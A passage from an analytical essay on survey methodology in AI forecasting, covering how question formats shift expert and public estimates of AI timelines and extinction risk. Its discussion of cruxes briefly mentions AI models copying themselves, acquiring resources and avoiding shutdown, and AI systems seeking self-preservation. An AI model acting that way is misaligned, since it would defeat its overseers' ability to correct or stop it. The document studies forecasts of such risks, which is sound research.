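where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100 percent. For *k* = 2 it simplifies to

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) e^(−t/θ)

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 and 60 percent within 40. A curve with *k* = 2 and θ = 19 gives 10, 28 and 62 percent, close to her answers. It reaches 50 percent after about 32 years, which is her implied date. If she had instead been asked for the years that match fixed probabilities, and her view matched this curve exactly, she would have answered 10, 32 and 74 years.

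With fixed probabilities, she states her 50 percent date herself, but with fixed years the analyst has to infer it. The inference is fairly reliable here because the date falls between two of her answers. It is much less reliable for a sceptic who says 5, 10 and 25 percent. Two gamma curves that both pass through 25 percent at 40 years reach 50 percent after 96 years (*k* = 1) and 70 years (*k* = 2), and both come within four percentage points of the sceptic's other two answers. A fitted 50 percent date so far beyond the last answer therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

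The analysts average all respondents' probabilities for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. Firm sceptics strongly influence this date. If 30 percent of respondents see no chance of a milestone this century, the others' probabilities must average 71 percent before the group average reaches 50 percent. This may widen the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, if more people see the automation of every job as very remote than see the automation of every task that way.

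A different summary can give a different impression of the same answers. Adamczewski prefers a chart of the median respondent and the middle half of the responses. The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* quotes his analysis and offers a bet to people whose timelines are much shorter than the median expert's.

The raw answers also needed cleaning. In 2023, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell for later years, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. The team deleted those answers. Seven of these people had also given probabilities for the three years that added up to 100 percent, as though the years were mutually exclusive options. Others wrote the year, "2033", instead of the number of years, "10".

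### A shift of seventeen years

In the 2023 survey, the question format shifted the HLMI date by 17 years. The combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2040 among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and in 2057 among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. Earlier rounds also produced later dates when the years were fixed. Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

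The difference between the two formats is larger than the 13-year change in the published date between 2022 and 2023. It doesn't explain that change, because AI Impacts used the same two formats in both rounds. Even the respondents asked about fixed years gave an earlier date in 2023 (34 years away) than the whole sample gave in 2022 (37 years away). An organizer who keeps the wording constant can track changes in opinion even when the wording biases the forecasts.

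Fixed years may give later dates partly because asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90 percent assumes there is such a year. A few respondents typed "never" or "infinity", which the analysts coded as 100 million years. Others with similar doubts may have given an ordinary number because they were asked for one. With fixed years, a doubter can enter low probabilities. Koehler's account of hypothetical thinking also fits, since respondents have to imagine the milestone as nearly certain before they can date it. Even if both explanations are right, fixed years may also make people too cautious.

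Random assignment makes it possible to measure how much the format shifted these researchers' answers, but not which half was closer to the truth. Grace and colleagues say they don't know whether one format is more accurate. They weight the two equally, which is a reasonable compromise, but the combined forecast is seven years too late if the fixed-probability format gives the right answer and ten years too early if the fixed-year format does.

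The accuracy of the two question formats can only be judged by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Alongside HLMI, the survey covers dozens of narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and the 2023 round repeated 32 of them from 2016. The ten-year forecasts from 2016 fall due in 2026, so someone could now compare how accurate the two formats were. Deciding which milestones had been met would take some judgment, because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of choosing to. The format that was more accurate on these narrower milestones might also be less accurate on HLMI.

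### Dates for machine consciousness

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave years for fixed probabilities.

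| Group | Fixed dates: median probability | Fixed probabilities: median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |
| US adults | 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the median forecasts (p = 0.88). This is some evidence against the rule that fixed years always give later dates. But a test of the medians can miss a difference at the upper end, and the raw answers seem to contain one. Researchers given fixed years put the chance at 70 percent by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities said it would reach 90 percent by then. The difference between formats is larger among the public.

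The form with fixed probabilities had no option for "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates earlier and less reliable. They separately asked how likely it was that AI systems would never have subjective experience. The researchers' median answer was 10 percent, but the mean was 29 percent. Someone who gives "never" a 29 percent chance can't name a year in which the probability reaches 90 percent, because it can't exceed 71 percent. An organizer using fixed probabilities should therefore ask about "never" first, and then ask for dates assuming the event happens.

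### Four questions about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It also asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and to divide 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Grace and colleagues reported the answers.

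| What the question asked about | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad impact (one of five options) | 14% | 5% | 9% | 5% |

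Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, since every median is 5 or 10 percent, and these medians do show that the typical respondent doesn't regard the risk as negligible. But the question about losing control received a higher probability than the general question in both years, even though it is narrower. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This resembles the Istanbul result, where naming a cause raised the estimate for the outcome. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

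Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions raise the subject of extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that they leave the abilities of the imagined AI unclear. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, but the survey's own results suggest that a more specific question would not have given lower numbers. The version about losing control comes closest to naming a mechanism, and its answers were the highest. (AI Impacts has separately tested how arguments for AI risk change people's estimates.)

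The five-option question produced the lowest mean, 9 percent, even though its "extremely bad" option could include outcomes less severe than extinction. Respondents could see the good outcomes beside the bad ones and had to make their answers add up to 100 percent, which probably lowered the highest answers. Partition dependence would also predict a lower figure, because an equal share for one of five options is 20 percent, while a yes-or-no question suggests 50 percent. The median was 5 percent for both this question and the general one, so the format seems to have mostly affected people who gave high estimates.

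The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an extremely bad impact fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean answer to the general extinction question rose slightly. A reporter could have cited the same survey to say that researchers' fears had fallen by a third or that they had not changed.

In the 2024 round the median for the general question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about two points. Portfolio.hu reports that across the three direct versions combined, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25. It contrasts this with another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. The samples and methods differ, and the results don't conflict, because a researcher can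 give extinction a 10 percent chance when asked and still worry more about disinformation from day to day.

### After human-level AI

To ask about takeoff, AI Impacts has respondents suppose that HLMI exists. Some then judge the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further improvements, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster (an "intelligence explosion"). Others give the probability of explosive technological improvement, or of machines vastly better than people at all professions, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. About 300 people answered each question in 2023.

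| Question (median answer) | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive improvement within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive improvement within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

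These answers hardly changed over seven years, while the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about when human-level AI will arrive than about what will follow. But the medians could also be steady because people without a firm opinion choose the same convenient numbers each time.

Respondents gave the argument roughly an even chance of being correct, but gave explosive improvement within two years only a 20 percent chance. The different time limits may explain the gap, since a loop that takes four years would satisfy the argument but not the two-year question. The wording may also contribute, because respondents read a causal story before judging the argument, and such stories tend to raise estimates. The argument is only that the loop "could" cause a tenfold acceleration, and a person can agree with that and still think it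 probably won't happen. The survey's questions about 2 and 30 years are therefore a better source for forecasts of takeoff speed.

The takeoff answers are also relevant to the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that, within 30 years of HLMI, machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. That is a higher standard than full automation of labour, which requires machines only to be better and cheaper. Yet the group's separate forecasts for the two milestones put full automation 69 years after HLMI. The comparison is rough, because different people answered and the time between two 50 percent dates isn't the same as the expected wait between two events. Still, researchers who start from HLMI and then consider the professions don't seem to expect a delay of seven decades. This makes it less likely that the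 gap reflects a settled belief that occupations will be automated long after tasks, and more likely that it comes from how the two questions lead people to think.

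## The 2022 existential-risk tournament: percentages, odds and anchors

AI Impacts has each researcher answer alone and offers no reward for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a far more demanding protocol, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. They were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023). Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and let them converge on good predictions, but they didn't converge. A public survey that accompanied the tournament found a framing effect far larger than any in the AI Impacts surveys.

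### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The tournament's 172 questions had resolution dates from 2024 to 2100. Participants first forecast alone. In later stages, they held team discussions, revised their forecasts and wrote out their reasons.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasts of distant events cannot be scored in time to reward anyone, and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. The institute therefore paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast.

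Reciprocal scoring is the name for that second reward, and it is a form of intersubjective resolution. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance between a forecaster's prediction and the group's median. She believes that an event has a 20 percent chance, but she expects the others' median to be either 2 or 6 percent, with equal probability. If she predicts *r*, her expected penalty is

0.5(*r* − 2)² + 0.5(*r* − 6)² = (*r* − 4)² + 4

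Her best prediction is 4 percent, regardless of her own estimate of 20 percent. Her score is evidence about the event only if people who are good at predicting their peers' answers are also good at forecasting events. The institute cites some evidence that such people forecast more accurately over short periods, but it doesn't know whether this holds over long ones.

Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring, which measures this skill, put it at 0.088 percent. The better judges may have seen less danger, but the scoring method could also explain the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues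 (2025) found that people with strong concerns about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone with an unusually high estimate will score badly, whatever the true risk.

### The medians, and how little they moved

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI.

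| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

How close the two groups look depends on whether their forecasts are compared by difference or by ratio. For 2030, the experts' median is only 0.02 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', but it is 200 times as large. Estimates also varied enormously within each group. Even excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The expert median is based on just 29 people.

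Morris says that the institute had expected participants to converge, but after months of argument they disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI nearly as much as they had at the beginning. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

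Several participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had a more mundane explanation, which was the format. They discussed questions in written comment threads, feedback could take over a week, and teams had about a dozen people who knew each other mostly by anonymous usernames. One superforecaster thought that two weeks of discussion had achieved most of what nearly three months did, and that the organizers had spread people over too many questions. These complaints make the tournament a weaker test of whether argument can change minds. The institute later held a smaller, more tightly organized debate among people who disagreed about AI.

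About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on extinction risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at about 51 percent against 19 percent. A commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project are probably more open to unusual conclusions. The experts' median risk estimate may therefore be higher than the one AI specialists in general would give after the same exercise.

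### One chance in fifteen million

The institute also put its questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute changed the format. It first showed respondents ten examples of probabilities, including:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands on tails
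- 1 in 300,000: lightning kills a person at some point in their life
- 1 in 10,000,000: a random newborn becomes president of the United States

Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first estimate fell from 5 percent, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, and the second fell by a factor of 600,000.

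No fact about extinction had changed between the surveys, so learning is very unlikely to explain the change in answers. But the institute changed both the units and the examples and tested only two of the four possible combinations, so the results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Without the examples | With the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not tested |
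| "1 in X" | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The units could matter because people usually see percentages in contexts like elections, where most values lie between 5 and 95, and "1 in X" odds in contexts like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" might write 1 percent when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. The examples could act as anchors. The median answer was close to the newborn's chance of becoming president, as one would expect if people looked for the rarest events on the list and put extinction near them.

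There is a little evidence that the units alone don't explain the change. In the percentage format, the public's median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001 percent, so at least half of the respondents were able and willing to write numbers far below 1 percent. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed the missing comparison, in which one group would see rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning, and another would see common examples written as odds, such as "1 in 6" for a die or "1 in 100" for dying in a car accident. Respondents also saw the percentage format first, so further reflection may have contributed, though it is unlikely to explain a change this large.

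The lower figure is not very plausible as an estimate, so it may not be what people really believe, even when they have had help with small numbers. At a constant rate, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction over 78 years means humanity would last more than a billion years on average, several times longer than mammals have existed. Respondents who give that figure are unlikely to have worked out what it implies, and those who give 5 percent may not have either.

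The change of format affected the relative sizes of the risk estimates much less than their absolute levels. AI's median was 40 percent of the median for all causes in the first format and 50 percent in the second. An organizer who only needs to rank dangers may therefore get usable answers from a question even if the absolute probabilities it produces are useless. The tournament also asked for a direct comparison, in the form of how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters estimated the danger to be much lower.

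### Five percent in the reading material

If examples can shift the public's answers this much, earlier forecasts might also have shifted those of the tournament's participants. Their background material on AI risk listed seven estimates: 5 percent, 1 in 10, 5 percent, 5 percent, "0 to 10%", 0.05 percent and 5 percent. A critic pointed out that four of the seven were 5 percent. He suspected that the experts had been afraid to stray far from that number, and that the superforecasters were less influenced by it and noticed that most of the estimates came from a single community.

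The AI experts' median of 3 percent is close to 5 percent. The list may have influenced them, or they may already have agreed with the people who made the earlier estimates, since many of them came from the same community. The superforecasters received the same list, and their median was 0.38 percent. Everyone received the list, so there is no comparison group that forecast without it.

It is not even certain whether the list raised or lowered forecasts. One participant, whose own estimate was 22 percent, thought many people had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 1-in-10 figure as the alarmist position and hadn't wanted to exceed it. In that case, the list would have lowered some forecasts. Anchoring on a percentage causes the largest proportional distortion for people who think the risk is tiny. With invented weights of three quarters on the forecaster's belief and one quarter on the 5 percent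 anchor, someone who believes 22 percent answers about 18 percent, while someone who believes 0.01 percent answers 1.26 percent, or 126 times their belief. If forecasters adjusted by ratios instead, the same weights would raise 0.01 percent to only about 0.05 percent.

An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, offered a reasonable but inconclusive defence. The employee argued that most of the experts had already formed views on these topics, so the format had less room to affect them, and that superforecasters handle probabilities more fluently than the public. The employee also said that the team had thought a lot about framing but little about this effect, and that its size had surprised them.

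The superforecasters' median of 0.0001 percent for 2030 supports the defence, since it shows they didn't feel confined to whole percentages. But in the earlier experiments, experience with the subject or with probability weakened the biases without removing them, and forecasters could be "less affected than the public" and still be affected a lot. A commenter imagined that the "1 in X" format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The median for AI extinction by 2100 would then be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts, and the gap between the groups would almost disappear. No published experiment appears to have tested both formats on either group.

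Morris says that people mostly ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. In 2023 the institute planned to check whether top forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities contradict each other, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. It was also testing new ways of asking for tiny probabilities. One possibility it raised was to ask forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, that of a lightning strike. Relative judgments have been found to be more stable, which favors this approach, but the "1 in X" survey suggests that the choice of comparison could itself change the answer. In 2025 the institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work. Ezra Karger, its research director, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters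 and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit such forecasts well, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### Who has been right about AI so far

One way to choose between 3 percent and 0.38 percent would be to trust whichever group forecasts AI better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The three tests are MATH, which consists of competition math problems, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts.

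| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so it is safer to treat them as something closer to one surprise, which the experts had considered two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios would make the results 65 times more likely on the experts' forecasts, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

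The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters, and the true figure was 0.01 million. On these questions, experts expected faster change in their own field than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The superforecasters' caution seems to be a sensible general rule that didn't work for AI.

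Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend. Both groups easily outperformed the educated public.

More recent questions show the same order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a modest amount. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion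 by July. Most forecasters expected AI to complete tasks that take skilled people three hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey also appear to have been far off on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully validated the proof.

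Todd belongs to the LEAP panel and scores his own forecasts along with the others', calling two of his own much too slow. Scoring in October 2026 makes cautious forecasters look somewhat worse, because a forecast for the end of the year can already have proved too low, but one that is too high so far can still come true. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Still, superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities in both sets of questions, written years apart, which is a good reason to give their dates for future capabilities less weight than the experts'.

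### From benchmarks to extinction

It is a much weaker reason to prefer the experts' extinction figure. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter did not consistently lean towards either side. Most of those questions were not about AI, so the result can't rule out a connection between skill on AI questions and views on AI risk.

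A forecast of extinction also depends on how dangerous powerful AI would be, and mathematics benchmarks provide little evidence about that. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance of very powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.76 percent chance that it would then cause extinction. Her overall forecast is 0.38 percent. If rapid progress convinces her that powerful AI is certain, her forecast rises only to 0.76 percent, about a quarter of the experts' 3 percent. To reach 3 percent, she would have to decide that such systems are more dangerous than she had thought, perhaps because their early arrival leaves less time to prepare.

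The tournament's organizers had hoped that some short-run questions would separate the two camps. Morris admits that many failed, because people who disagreed strongly about extinction expected much the same events by 2030. The camps do differ on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only slightly more, 99 percent against 91.

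Longer forecasting records are rare. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. The result is encouraging for experts on slow-moving dangers, although these specialists could learn from earlier cases of countries acquiring nuclear weapons. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends superforecasting against critics who prefer to concentrate on extreme risks, concedes that it is unclear how much the method's techniques improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

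Waiting would not help much either in showing which group forecast better. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, and the AI experts put it at 0.02 percent. If humanity reaches 2030, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.0002 times the probability the experts did. If AI has caused no extinction by 2100, the ratio will still be only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

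## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk: asking what would change a forecast

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for events that would change their minds. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, the two sides of a dispute learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would persuade them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the sides finished almost as far apart as they had started. The median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in one group and 0.12 percent in the other.

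### Two months of argument

The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organizers expected to put it above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first of these concerned participants. Because the organizers picked people for their opposing views, the two groups' medians can't be generalized to all superforecasters or AI experts.

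An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The project ran through April and May 2023:

1. Everyone forecast the catastrophe. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists.
2. The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views.
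3. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, mostly events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030.
4. The organizers turned the most promising ideas into 33 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four further questions.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even this small convergence was partly a reaction to news. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of policymakers and the public.

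The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have put them, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side seems to treat the outcome it expects as the default and to think the other outcome would require a long chain of events.

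### Scoring a crux

The institute scores a crux by how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her belief, which it calls the value of information. Suppose she gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance, gives the crux a 30 percent chance, and would raise her forecast to 34 percent if the crux happened. Her forecast if it doesn't happen, *x*, follows from these numbers, because her two possible future forecasts must average out to her present one:

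0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × *x* = 20, so *x* = 14

If a forecaster has a 30 percent chance of raising her forecast by 14 percentage points and a 70 percent chance of lowering it by 6, the expected size of the change is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 points. The upward and downward parts are both 4.2 points. They should always be equal, because a forecaster who expects the news to raise her forecast on average should raise it now.

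If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, her forecast would move by 32 points on average (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20). By this measure the crux is worth 26 percent of the maximum. The institute uses a logarithmic measure instead, because it thinks a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18. When a belief moves from *p* to *q*, the change counts as

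*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For this forecaster the expected change is 0.3 × 0.0534 + 0.7 × 0.0123 = 0.0246. The oracle would be worth 0.5004, so the same crux now scores only 4.9 percent of the maximum. The institute's published percentages therefore look small even for events that would change a forecast considerably.

A crux can matter a lot to one person without narrowing a disagreement. Suppose one forecaster is at 20 percent and would move to 34 percent if the crux happened and 14 percent if it didn't, while a sceptic would stay at 0.2 percent either way. The gap between them is 19.8 points, and it would become 33.8 if the crux happened and 13.8 if it didn't. If both give the crux a 30 percent chance, the expected gap is still 19.8 points.

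Now suppose the sceptic gives the crux only a 2 percent chance. The institute combines the two forecasters' probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 8.6 percent, and the expected gap falls to 15.5. The gap narrows entirely because the two disagree about how likely the crux is. At the combined probability, the crux probably won't happen, and the concerned forecaster will then lower their forecast. The institute measures this kind of change with a score called the value of discrimination.

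### Which events would matter

The crux that did most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, while the next best crux led for only seven pairs.

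Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair whose result was the median:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Crux happens | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap starts at 22.7 percentage points, and the combined probability of the crux is 22 percent. On the logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 percent, hence the study's headline finding that a leading crux would close about 5 percent of the gap. In percentage points, the numbers in the table give a fall of about 1 point. As in the constructed example, most of the convergence would come from the case where METR finds nothing and the concerned participant lowers their forecast slightly.

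The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1 percent, if METR found these abilities, but the median sceptic saw only a 1 percent chance of this happening. Some of the concerned participants thought such a finding would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would show that the tests were working.

For each group, the most informative crux resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their forecasts most if the median superforecaster from the tournament reached 5 percent. The concerned group would change theirs most if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates. That halving would lower the concerned group's median from 25 to 6 percent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their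 forecasts. For the median pair, the question about alignment researchers was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10 percent.

These answers show whom the participants trust, but not what evidence would persuade them. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expect their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. Even so, someone who wants to know what to watch for learns little from an answer like "my colleagues becoming worried".

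The only top crux the groups shared was their peers' opinions. The concerned group's other top cruxes included a war between major powers and a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment. The sceptics' other top cruxes included the arrival of technology capable of causing extinction and an AI system swaying an election on its own initiative.

Six questions had zero value for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year and whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI. Poor wording may explain some of these results. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this had zero value, and one participant said such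 examples were easy to produce.

### Later dates and broader harms

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about other bad outcomes and later dates. The "bad outcomes" in the table are extinction, the world's population halving, and average life evaluation falling below 4 out of 10, each because of AI.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
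| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The definition of the event greatly changes the ratio between the two groups' forecasts. In percentage points, though, a broader definition widens the gap, and only the later deadline narrows it. The concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the following centuries. Several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high, so the first row alone would wrongly suggest that they weren't worried.

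The list of bad outcomes may have raised the sceptics' answers through unpacking, but the organizers did not put the question to a second group without the list, so its effect on the 7.6 and 30 percent is untested. The answers on extinction show no sign of unpacking. The survey split extinction into misuse by people, deliberate action by AI and accident. The sceptics' medians for the three add up to 0.06 percent, half their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's add up to 15.5 percent, also below their figure for existential catastrophe. This comparison is rough, because medians don't have to add up and the question on existential catastrophe also covered collapse.

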